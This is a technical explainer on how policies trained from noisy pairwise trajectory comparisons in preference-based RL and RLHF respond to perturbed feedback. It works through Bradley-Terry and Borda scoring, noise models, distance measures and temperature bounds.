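# How sensitive are policies learned from noisy trajectory comparisons to changes in the feedback?

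## From trajectory comparisons to a policy

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a computer system when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. A person, or increasingly another AI model, compares two examples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to behave more like the chosen examples. An influential early version trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models and has become a standard stage in building chatbots.

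The people comparing trajectories get tired, misread things and disagree with each other. Some of their answers would be different on another day. Those differences might hardly affect the trained policy, or a few of them might be enough to change its behaviour. Much depends on what the algorithm does with the answers before it updates the policy. It can average them, fit a statistical model to them, or use them directly in training.

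### Trajectories and policies

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the idea with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, say 65°F, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. One possible policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F. More often, a policy gives each action a probability in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as every temperature and action recorded in order while the thermostat runs for an hour.

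A policy makes some trajectories likelier than others. The probability of a whole trajectory is the probability of its first state, multiplied at every step by

policy(action | state) × P(next state | state, action)

Training can change only the policy factor, because physics determines how fast the room warms. Language models are simpler. The prompt is treated as the state and the whole response as one action, so the response is the trajectory and its probability depends only on the policy. For software agents, the probability of a trajectory depends on the environment too. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, trained coding agents that took up to 40 steps of searching, editing and testing in a repository, and the record of one attempt is one trajectory.

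### Why ask for comparisons

A pairwise preference is a judgement that one trajectory is better than another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of trajectory clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and declined pairs were left out of the data. An answer took three to five seconds. Simulated robots trained on 700 answers per task did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward, a numerical score that the experimenters knew but hid from the robots trained on answers.

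Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found, while running their experiments, that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. A score out of ten may seem more informative than a choice between two trajectories, but raters can use the scale differently. The paper's measurements don't test how consistent people are, because a program supplied perfect answers of both kinds. In those tests, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical totals on the robot tasks, and neither was consistently ahead on Atari.

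Later studies gave firmer evidence that people agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, which could by itself have made the rankings more consistent, but comparisons still produced more agreement when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. In a much smaller study, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight raters judge how well captions fitted images. The raters were faster on average, and agreed more, when comparing than when rating.

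Comparisons have drawbacks too. They don't show how good either option is in absolute terms, so the winner may still be poor. Lambert notes that the chosen response in a language-model dataset is often just the less bad of the two. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on judging generated video, points out that forcing a choice between near-equals adds noise, though it also cites a multi-level rating scheme whose raters agreed little better than chance in one trial. For some tasks, even a relative judgement takes subject knowledge and careful thought, according to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes the greater ease of comparing as an assumption behind the field, which seems about right as a general statement.

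The judge can be a model instead of a human. In Wu and colleagues' work on coding, the policy being trained compared pairs of its own attempts at the same task, partly because comparisons don't require a scale of quality that holds across tasks. The extra signal raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, from 32.1% to 34.7%.

### From labels to scores

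The data are labels, each recording that one trajectory was preferred to another, and win probabilities determine how often each label occurs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the win probability of A over B, written P(A ≻ B), as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A. A win probability of 90% can mean that one person in ten firmly prefers B, or that everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake one time in ten. We can't distinguish these cases from the win probability alone.

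Large training runs rarely tabulate these probabilities because most pairs of responses are never compared. Instead, the algorithm treats each label as a sample from the underlying probability. Some methods use the labels to give each trajectory a score and then build the policy from the scores, while others build the policy directly from the labels.

The Borda count is the simplest score. It is a trajectory's average win probability against a stated set of opponents:

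Borda(A) = average of P(A ≻ X) over the opponents X

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century. In the election version, described in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), a candidate whom a voter ranks r-th among M earns M − r points, one for each candidate ranked lower. Averaging the points over voters and dividing by M − 1 gives the candidate's average win probability against the others. For comparison data, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) estimates the count as wins divided by comparisons. The choice of opponents matters a good deal because a trajectory that meets weak opponents more often gets a higher count even if nobody's preferences change.

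The Bradley-Terry model instead gives each trajectory a score s and ties win probabilities to differences between scores:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The difference s(A) − s(B) is the log-odds that A beats B. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2.2 means about 90%. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable, or equivalently, minimising the sum of −log P(winner ≻ loser) over all labels. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. In practice, a neural network produces the scores. Christiano and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward for each step of a clip, then summed the rewards to get the clip's score. They also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because raters make mistakes even when one clip is obviously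 better.

Halpern and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry scores and Borda counts rank trajectories in the same order under ideal conditions, where the win probabilities are known and each trajectory's score can be set independently. The two methods can still differ in the gaps between the scores, which affect the policy.

An unaggregated method puts each comparison, rating or person's ranking into policy training without first combining them into one score per trajectory. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a compact example. Write π(A) for the probability that the policy gives to A's actions, and let α be a positive constant. The predicted win probability is then

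P(A ≻ B) = π(A)^α / (π(A)^α + π(B)^α)

and training again minimises −log P(winner ≻ loser), this time by changing the policy itself. Every label pushes the winner's probability up relative to the loser's. The algebra is that of Bradley-Terry with α log π(A) in the place of the score, so in a sense a score survives inside the policy, although nobody fits one beforehand. Nash learning from human feedback goes further. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the method treats training as a game between policies and looks for one whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival. That works even when preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

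"Unaggregated" is a convenient label here, not a fixed term in the literature. The nearest established name is "direct alignment algorithms", which Lambert uses for methods that optimise a policy on preference pairs without an intermediate reward model. That term is narrower because it excludes training on ratings.

### From scores to a policy

Scores do not act. A common way to turn them into behaviour is to make each trajectory's probability proportional to exp(score / temperature). With T for the temperature:

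π(A) = exp(s(A)/T) / (sum of exp(s(X)/T) over all trajectories X, including A)

The temperature T sets how strongly a difference in scores affects the policy. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the policy produces A about 2.7 times as often as B at a temperature of 1, and about 22,000 times as often at a temperature of 0.1. As T approaches zero, the policy approaches always producing the highest-scoring trajectory, and as T grows, it approaches producing all trajectories equally often.

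The formula also follows from the usual training objective for language models. RLHF maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. Halpern and colleagues give the exact optimum, in which each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(score / temperature) and rescaled so that the total is 1. If the starting policy gives all responses equal probability, this reduces to the formula above. Older work on learning from demonstrations used the same form. According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the probability of a trajectory in that work is proportional to exp(total reward), which is the case T = 1.

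Halpern and colleagues and Lambert use the symbol β differently. For Halpern and colleagues, it is the inverse of the temperature, so a large β means a sharp policy. Lambert uses it for the temperature itself, which multiplies the penalty, so a large β keeps the model close to where it started.

Real training only approximates this optimum. Outside language models, the environment also limits what a policy can achieve. For example, no policy can warm a room faster than its heater allows.

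### The running example

Suppose there are three trajectories, A, B and C, such as three responses to one prompt. Judges compare all three pairs equally often, the starting policy gives each trajectory the same probability, and training can change these probabilities freely. Each trajectory's opponents are the other two, weighted equally. The perturbation (the specified change to the feedback) affects one pair.

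| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 90% | 80% |
| B beats C | 90% | 90% |
| A beats C | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The 98.8% comes from the Bradley-Terry model, under which any two of the three win probabilities determine the third (*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, 2024). A win probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The odds multiply along the chain from A to B to C, giving 81 to 1, or 98.8%. The feedback before the change therefore fits the model exactly.

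Afterwards, a Bradley-Terry model can only approximate the judges' preferences, because no three scores reproduce all three figures. Under the model, odds of 4 to 1 and 9 to 1 imply odds of 36 to 1 for A over C, or 97.3%, but the judges still favour A 98.8% of the time.

With 100 labels on the pair A and B, the perturbation reverses ten of them. Careless judges or a different mix of judges could cause this. A still ranks ahead of B, and B ahead of C. How much probability does A lose under each method, and at which temperatures? Does C's probability also change, even though no judgement about C has changed?

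## Choosing the perturbation and measuring the change

Sensitivity is how much the policy changes divided by how much the feedback changes. Neither quantity has a standard unit, so an experimenter has to choose one for each. These choices can make the same training method look steady or fragile.

The running example's drop from 90% to 80% could come from careless judges, a different mix of judges or a habit of favouring whichever response comes first. These causes affect the other pairs differently, so each is a separate perturbation to test.

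### What to change in the feedback

Most earlier work on noisy preferences used independent flips, as Li, Kethireddy and Das note in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The experimenter reverses each label with the same probability e, whatever the trajectories are. A can then win a label in two ways. Either the judge preferred A and the label survived, which has probability p(1 − e), or the judge preferred B and the flip gave A the win, which has probability (1 − p)e. Together:

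new p = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

A flip rate of 10% lowers A's win probability from 90% to 82%, or from 98.8% to 89.0%, but leaves a probability of 50% unchanged. Lowering 90% to 80% takes a flip rate of 12.5%, rather than 10%, because some flips turn B's wins into A's. At a flip rate of 50%, every win probability becomes 50%. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) used flip rates of 10%, 30% and 50% on labels recording which of two preferences was stronger. It treats the 50% run as an ablation, a test of training without the signal, because the labels then carry no information.

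Real annotators probably make more mistakes when two trajectories are hard to tell apart. To imitate them, replace the constant e with a flip probability q that shrinks as the gap in true reward, Δ, grows:

new p = (1 − 2q(|Δ|))p + q(|Δ|)

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, keeps q below one half, so judges still favour the better trajectory on average even when the gap is tiny. Li and colleagues use a harsher perturbation. They rank pairs by how close the learned reward model's scores are, then reverse every label in the closest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, so the learner gets consistent evidence for the wrong order on those pairs. Two studies can therefore both report errors near ties at the same flip rate but have perturbed the data quite differently.

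Two trajectories can also look alike but differ a good deal in quality. Li and colleagues give the example of a soccer ball that an annotator can barely see. To model the mistakes this causes, they set the flip probability to min(1, 1/d²), where d is the distance between the two trajectories' recorded features.

Position bias depends on the order in which the judge sees the options. In the simplest model, the judge ignores the content with probability b and picks whatever came first:

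A shown first: new p = (1 − b)p + b

A shown second: new p = (1 − b)p

If the order is random, the average is (1 − b)p + b/2, which is the formula for independent flips with e = b/2. Under this formula, the average policy update keeps its direction, but its useful part is multiplied by 1 − b. Yu argues instead that position bias leaves the average update unchanged and only adds variance, provided the order is independent of the actions. A fixed order is worse. With b = 20%, a 90% win probability becomes 92% if A always comes first and 72% if A always comes second, and more data does not correct the error.

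Another model adds a constant γ to the score gap when A comes first and subtracts it when A comes second:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) ± γ)))

Both *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) use such a term. The term changes close calls most. With γ = 1 and A shown first, a 50% win probability for A rises to 73%, while a 90% probability rises only to 96%. Leaving the term out may make a biased judge look insensitive to quality. In an example from *OSCAR* (2026), the judge's fitted sensitivity to quality fell from 1 to 0.08 as the position effect rose from 0 to 4.

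These effects can be large when a language model is the judge. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four such judges saw each pair in both orders and picked the same slot twice on 24% to 53% of pairs. The top figure is hard to interpret because an unbiased judge choosing at random would do the same half the time. Which slot a judge favors is more informative. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's answers depended on the order in 908 cases. The model chose the second slot both times in 794 of these cases and the first slot both times in one.

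A noisier annotator is less responsive to differences in quality. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, model this by dividing the gap by a noise temperature, written n here to keep it apart from the policy temperature T:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))/n))

Doubling n halves the log-odds, so the new odds are the square root of the old. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so an annotator who was right 90% of the time is now right 75% of the time. Odds of 81 to 1 become 9 to 1, so 98.8% becomes 90%. The new win probabilities still fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with all the scores halved. Independent flips generally break the fit. With a 10% chance of flipping each label, the two 82% figures in the running example imply 95.4% for A over C under a Bradley-Terry model, but the actual figure is 89.0%.

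Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, multiply the gap by a number α for each annotator, which is the same as setting α = 1/n. An annotator with α near zero answers almost at random, and one with a negative α systematically prefers the worse trajectory. At α = −1, a 90% chance of preferring the better trajectory becomes a 10% chance.

Annotators can also answer carefully and simply have other goals. If a share m of them prefer A to B with probability r, then

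new p = (1 − m)p + m × r

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) uses the general form, which averages all annotators' win probabilities. For example, if 80% of annotators choose A 90% of the time and the other 20% choose it only 40% of the time, the average is 80%. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates such annotators by starting with a true reward that is a weighted sum of 20 features, w·x, and giving a second teacher the reward (w + μv)·x, where v is a random direction and μ sets how far the teacher's goal departs from the true one. This teacher's disagreements follow a pattern, so collecting more of its labels only makes the pattern clearer.

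The last perturbation is to remove labels. Keeping a random share k of N labels leaves the expected win probability alone and raises its standard error to √(p(1 − p)/(kN)). With 100 labels at 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, and with 25 it is 6. Selective removal changes the win probability itself. If k₁ is the share of A's wins that remain and k₂ the share of B's,

new p = k₁p / (k₁p + k₂(1 − p))

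Each perturbation in the table is chosen to lower A's win probability over B from 90% to 80%. The table also shows how each one changes A's win probability over C, which is 98.8% before the perturbation.

| Perturbation | Setting | A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Independent flips | e = 12.5% on every pair | 86.6% |
| Errors near ties | q = 12.5% for score gaps up to 2.2, zero above | 98.8% |
| Position bias, random order | b = 25% | 86.6% |
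| Noisier annotator | n = 1.58 | 94.1% |
| Other goals | 20% of annotators choose A over B 40% of the time | Depends on their view of C |
| Selective removal | Drop 50 of A's 90 wins over B | 98.8% |

The size of a perturbation therefore also needs a stated unit. Yu compares several kinds of noise at a matched flip rate of about 25%, which equalises the number of wrong labels but not the change in win probabilities. A flip rate of e moves a win probability of p by e × |1 − 2p|, so a 10% flip rate moves a win probability of 90% by 8 percentage points and doesn't move one of 50%.

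### How to measure the policy's movement

The crudest measure is the number of pairs that change places in the ranking. Kendall's τ puts this on a scale from 1, for the same order, to −1, for a complete reversal:

τ = 1 − 2 × (reversed pairs / all pairs)

*Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) uses τ to compare rankings of AI agents. When used to compare policies, τ misses any change in probability that preserves the order. In the running example, the perturbation doesn't change the order A, B, C, so τ stays at 1 however much probability A loses.

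Total variation directly measures the change in trajectory probabilities. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |π(X) − π′(X)|, where π is the policy before the perturbation and π′ is the policy after it. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.2 means that a fifth of the probability has moved to other trajectories.

KL divergence, Σ π′(X) log(π′(X)/π(X)), depends on ratios instead. It grows quickly when the new policy often produces outputs that the old policy almost never produced. Swapping π and π′ gives a different number, so researchers have to state which order they used. For tasks with many steps, KL divergence is easier to estimate than total variation. Both policies act in the same environment, so the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, and an experimenter can estimate the divergence by adding up log(π′(action | state)/π(action | state)) along sampled trajectories.

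Lost return is the fall in expected true reward. It can be negative, since a change in the feedback sometimes improves a policy by luck.

Suppose trajectories D and E each have a true reward of 10, and F is a failure with a reward of 0. One perturbation makes the policy produce E instead of D, and another makes it produce F more often.

| | D | E | F | Reversed pairs | Total variation | KL divergence | Lost return |
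|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 9% | 1% | | | | |
| After the swap | 9% | 90% | 1% | 1 of 3 | 0.81 | 1.87 | 0 |
| More failures | 82% | 10% | 8% | 0 of 3 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.7 |

The swap is the larger change by every measure except lost return. It loses no return, whereas the other perturbation makes failure eight times as likely. Total variation or KL divergence is the better choice for testing whether training is reproducible, while lost return is better for testing whether noise does harm. However, measuring lost return requires a true reward, which exists mainly in simulations.

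Even there, the true reward can be questionable. Yu had two language models compare attempts at landing a simulated spacecraft. On pairs where one craft came to rest and the other ran out of time, the models' choices matched the simulator's reward only 62% to 66% of the time. But in 76% of those timeouts, the craft was already standing motionless on both legs with its engines firing slightly. The instructions asked for a craft at rest on the pad, so many of the choices that lost return would have counted as mistakes were reasonable. When annotators have different goals, there may be no single true reward to measure against.

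Returns also have different units in different tasks, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rescale them so that a reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. In their main plots, they clip scores below −1. This makes the plots easier to read but hides how far below −1 a policy scores, so the unclipped scores matter more for a sensitivity test.

### Matching the policies before the perturbation

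Comparing how much the scores change, rather than how much the policy changes, doesn't work across methods because the scores have no common scale. Normalized Borda counts lie between 0 and 1, while Bradley-Terry scores are unbounded and their units are a convention. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), for instance, rescales Bradley-Terry scores to a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, and presents them alongside Borda counts that are numbers of wins. A change of 0.05 is negligible on that Bradley-Terry scale but substantial for a Borda count between 0 and 1.

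Using the same temperature for both methods doesn't solve the problem. Before the perturbation, the running example gives these scores and policies:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.944 | 0.500 | 0.056 |
| Bradley-Terry score | 2.197 | 0 | −2.197 |
| Borda policy, T = 1 | 48.7% | 31.2% | 20.0% |
| Bradley-Terry policy, T = 1 | 89.0% | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| Borda policy, T = 0.202 | 89.0% | 9.9% | 1.1% |

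At T = 1 the Borda policy is much flatter than the Bradley-Terry policy, so a change in the feedback has less effect on it. Comparing the methods at that temperature would make Borda counts look more robust just because their policy barely uses the feedback. Lowering the Borda temperature to 0.202 makes the two starting policies identical. At this lower temperature, a change of 0.05 in a Borda count shifts the log-odds of A over B by about 0.25, while the same change in a Bradley-Terry score at T = 1 shifts them by 0.05.

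The match is exact here because A leads B by as much as B leads C under both methods. Usually no temperature makes the policies identical, so the experimenter has to match a summary of their sharpness instead. A natural choice is the KL divergence from the starting policy. In the table, at T = 1, this divergence is 0.72 for the Bradley-Terry policy and 0.06 for the Borda policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cap this divergence to limit how far training may move a policy. In the unaggregated method described earlier, the constant α serves the same purpose as the temperature. If a method has no such constant, the experimenter can stop training at the same divergence.

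After matching, the measured sensitivity depends on whether the temperature stays fixed. Doubling the annotator's noise halves every Bradley-Terry score, and at T = 1 the probability of A falls from 89% to 69%. Halving the policy temperature would undo this, apart from sampling error. A fixed divergence budget would too, because it fixes the policy's sharpness, so only the relative sizes of the score gaps matter. The same method is therefore quite sensitive to a noisier annotator at a fixed temperature and insensitive at a fixed budget. Both conventions are valid, but results under one can't be compared with results under the other.

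### Separating noise in the feedback from variation in training

Two training runs on identical feedback rarely produce identical policies. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, the seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) determines the initial networks, the randomness of the environment, the trajectories sent to the annotator and the simulated labels. Total variation and KL divergence can't be negative, so two runs with different seeds will seem to show a change even if nobody perturbed the feedback.

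The remedy is to measure that background and subtract it:

excess change = average distance between clean and perturbed runs − average distance between clean runs

Diaz built a similar control for evaluating agents. He took two random trajectories from the same model on each task, treated them as coming from different models, and counted how often a measure falsely showed a difference between the models.

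Studies also need to define "clean" feedback, because some simulations always label the better trajectory as the winner and others draw the label from a Bradley-Terry model. When Aouad and colleagues switched from always-correct labels to Bradley-Terry draws, 33.6% of their 300,000 labels changed. A study that flips 10% of the drawn labels is therefore perturbing feedback that already contained many wrong labels.

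Aouad and colleagues kept the initial model, the order of comparisons and the evaluation responses the same in both conditions, so that only the labels differed. Pairing runs this way removes much of the background variation. A study that compares several training methods should also give each one the same errors. *PrefMoE* (2026) corrupts the same share of labels in the same way for every method. The experiment still needs several independent draws of the errors, since a single set of flips may happen to hit the labels that matter most.

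The more erratic the training, the more seeds a study needs. Yu ran ten seeds without added noise on Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm has to swing upwards. The average return was −128, but one seed ended below −400. If that seed had been in the noisy condition of a three-seed study, its low return would have been attributed to the noise. Earlier in the project, Yu had concluded from three seeds that learning from comparisons was the method least sensitive to its training settings, but dropped that conclusion when a ten-seed test didn't support it.

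Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also went from three seeds to nine for their main comparisons. They then discarded the two best and two worst runs and averaged the other five. This gives a steadier estimate of typical performance, but in a sensitivity test it could hide the result, because a perturbation that ruins two runs in nine would barely change the trimmed average. Reporting every seed, or at least the number that failed, avoids this.

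It also helps to count how many labels the perturbation actually changed. In some of Yu's Acrobot runs, all the early returns were equal, and a fallback in the code set the noise to almost zero. These runs would have looked like evidence of robustness, but Yu found the fault, discarded the runs and repeated them.

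## How a change in scores becomes a change in the policy

Borda counts and Bradley-Terry scores are calculated differently, but training turns both into a policy in the same way. How much a change in the scores affects the policy depends on the temperature and on how close the leading scores are. A change can have almost no effect, or a tiny change can produce a completely different policy.

### Policies that always take the best score

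Suppose two responses, G and H, have scores of 0.51 and 0.50, and the policy always produces the one with the higher score. If H's score rises by 0.02, the policy switches from always producing G to always producing H. The total variation distance between the old policy and the new one is 1, the largest possible. If the scores had started 0.0001 apart, a rise of 0.0002 would have had the same effect. Because the gap can be arbitrarily small, the policy is a discontinuous function of the scores, and its sensitivity to them has no upper limit.

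When one score is clearly ahead, a best-score policy doesn't change. In the running example, A has the highest score before and after the perturbation under both scoring methods, so the policy always produces A. A test on that example alone would make best-score policies look perfectly robust.

### The policy cliff

Xu (2025) analysed this problem for tasks with many steps in *The Policy Cliff*. Each action earns a reward, and a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount and 0 ≤ γ < 1. The value of an action is the total discounted reward from taking it and then acting optimally.

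If no single reward changes by more than δ, no value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). The proof is short. An action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the best value available in the next state. Write D for the largest change in any value. The immediate reward changes by at most δ and the best next value by at most D, so

D ≤ δ + γD, which gives D ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, reward changes of 0.01 move the values by at most 0.1. With γ = 0.99, they can move them by as much as 1, because small changes add up over a longer future.

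The values therefore change smoothly, but the set of best actions can change abruptly. A small enough change can't add a clearly worse action to the set, but it can remove a tied one. To prove this, Xu starts with two tied actions and adds ε to the value of the one the policy doesn't choose, which forces the policy to switch however small ε is. He then works backwards to find rewards that would produce the new values, and these differ from the old rewards by at most ε(1 + γ).

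The policy still jumps if it chooses at random among tied actions. A policy that splits its probability equally among m tied actions puts all of it on one action once the tie breaks. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten.

Ties in quality are probably common in language tasks. Xu notes that if a reward checks only the final answer, every line of reasoning that reaches that answer earns the same reward. Learned scores seldom tie exactly, but the gaps between equally good responses can be arbitrary. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One popular reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3, Barbora Strýcová at −1.7 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although all three won titles that year. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored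 −18.8, higher than Farah. A best-score policy would always choose Djokovic over Strýcová because of a 0.4 difference unrelated to correctness.

Viswanathan and colleagues propose grouping responses that the reward model can't reliably distinguish and giving each group one score. In their tests on maths and instruction-following, this was never significantly worse than training on the raw scores and was often much better. Small score changes within a group no longer have any effect, but a small change can still push a response near a boundary into the next group, so grouping may move some of the abrupt jumps without removing them.

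Switching from G to H lowers the original score by only 0.01, but Xu argues that the policy's behaviour matters in itself when people read the output. For example, if the reward doesn't measure format, two correct answers may receive the same reward even though one ignores the format the user asked for. In Go, by contrast, two moves that win equally often are interchangeable.

### Smoothing the policy with randomness

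Entropy regularization removes the cliff. It adds α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, to the reward. The best policy then follows the earlier formula for turning scores into a policy, with α as the temperature and action values in place of trajectory scores. Such a policy is known as a softmax policy. Xu proves that in every state

total variation ≤ δ / (2α(1 − γ))

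The probabilities now shift gradually near a tie. At α = 1 and γ = 0.9, reward changes of up to 0.01 can move at most 5% of the probability in any state.

The drawback is that the policy sometimes chooses an action with a lower score. For a single choice among N options, its average score falls short of the best score by at most T log N, where T is the temperature. This follows because the regularized policy maximises its average score plus T times its entropy. Always taking the best option has zero entropy, so the maximum is at least the best score, and entropy is never more than log N. With three trajectories, the limit is 1.10 at a temperature of 1 and 0.11 at a temperature of 0.1. Xu notes that the extra randomness may also make outputs less decisive and may let through flawed responses that score only slightly below the best.

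Some earlier papers called regularized policies robust in a different sense. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that the best policy under a regularized objective is also best under a worst-case reward chosen by an adversary. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) adds that plain entropy regularization protects only against increases in reward, while a KL penalty towards a reference policy also protects against decreases. Both results concern how well a policy does when the reward changes, not how far the policy would move if we retrained it on the changed reward.

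### Xu's perturbation experiments

Xu also trained a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model. Model-1 and Model-2 were trained on the same prompts in the same proportions and differed only by a slight modification to the safety reward model. Model-3 used Model-1's reward models, but its training data left out about 200 prompts that annotators had struggled to classify as unsafe or normal.

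Modifying one of the three reward models and removing the 200 prompts each led to large differences on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data. Each change shifted results across many of the tests.

Xu presents this as strong evidence that the policy is brittle, but it is much weaker evidence that ties are the cause. With only one size of perturbation, we can't distinguish a discontinuous change in the policy from a steep but continuous one, and "slight" is too vague to show how far the scores moved. A better test would change the safety scores by progressively smaller amounts and check whether the change in the policy shrinks too. It would also need repeated runs with identical rewards as a baseline, which Xu doesn't report. Xu also measures outcomes with benchmark scores, which can miss large changes in the policy or exaggerate small ones.

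The runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, so the theorem about unregularized policies doesn't strictly apply. If we treat the coefficient as the temperature in a one-step task, a reward change of 0.002 is enough for the smooth bound to allow a total variation of 1, the maximum. The algorithm also normalised rewards within groups of eight responses, which can magnify small differences between responses with nearly equal rewards. Either the small coefficient or the normalisation could produce large shifts in the policy without an exact tie.

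The theory treats the combination of the three reward models as a weighted average with fixed weights that add up to 1. Changing one model by δ changes the average by at most δ, and by less if the other models have any weight. Averaging alone therefore can't explain a large effect. In practice, the weights might shift as the rewards change. Xu leaves that case for later work and acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic quantitative tests.

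### A general bound on the change

For policies built with a temperature, we can bound how much the policy changes without knowing how the scores arose. Let π₀ be the starting policy, s(X) the score of trajectory X and T the temperature. As before, the trained policy π gives X a probability proportional to π₀(X) × exp(s(X)/T). Changing each score by d(X) gives a new policy π′. Suppose all the changes lie in an interval of width w. For example, if one score rises by 0.03, another falls by 0.07 and the rest change by amounts in between, then w = 0.1.

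Start by dividing the new probability of X by the old one. The starting policy and the old scores cancel:

π′(X) / π(X) = exp(d(X)/T) / M

Here M is the average of exp(d/T) over trajectories drawn from the old policy. It keeps the new probabilities adding up to 1.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over trajectories drawn from the new policy. Write E′ for that average:

KL = E′[d]/T − log M

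The ratio also lets us express M as an average under the new policy. Multiplying π′(X) by exp(−d(X)/T) gives π(X)/M, and these terms add up to 1/M. So −log M equals log E′[exp(−d/T)], and

KL = E′[d]/T + log E′[exp(−d/T)]

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, limits the last term. If a random quantity Y always lies in an interval of width c, then

log E[exp(Y)] ≤ E[Y] + c²/8

In our case Y is −d/T and c is w/T. The last term is therefore at most −E′[d]/T + w²/(8T²). The two averages of d cancel, leaving

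KL ≤ w² / (8T²)

The 8 comes from a limit on variance and a factor of one half from the proof of the lemma. A quantity confined to an interval of width c has a variance of at most c²/4, reached when half the probability is at each end.

Raginsky and Nedić (2013), in *Online Discrete Optimization in Social Networks in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty*, prove this bound while studying networks of people who balance costs against their default habits. It holds for any starting policy. It also holds if we swap the old and new policies in the KL divergence, since the same steps work in reverse. They then apply Pinsker's inequality, under which total variation is at most √(KL/2), to get

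total variation ≤ w / (4T)

If no score moves by more than δ in either direction, w is at most 2δ and the limit becomes δ/(2T). Xu's formula gives the same limit for single-step tasks, where γ = 0.

### What the temperature does

In the table, one of two trajectories gains 0.1 on the other, so w = 0.1. In the "tied" column, the two start with equal scores and equal probabilities. In the last column, the trajectory that gains starts 1 point behind, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.9.

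| Temperature | Limit on KL divergence | Limit on total variation | Actual total variation, tied | Actual total variation, gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00125 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.00008 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | Practically 0 |

Cutting the temperature tenfold multiplies the limit on KL divergence by 100 and the limit on total variation by 10. At the two higher temperatures, the actual change near a tie almost reaches the limit. At a temperature of 0.01, the limit on total variation is 2.5, which is useless because total variation can't exceed 1.

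The last column shows the opposite trend. A lower temperature makes the policy less sensitive when one trajectory scores clearly higher, because the policy already produces that trajectory nearly all the time. At low temperatures, the policy is therefore sensitive mainly near ties. In the limit of zero temperature, the policy doesn't change until two scores cross, and then it switches completely.

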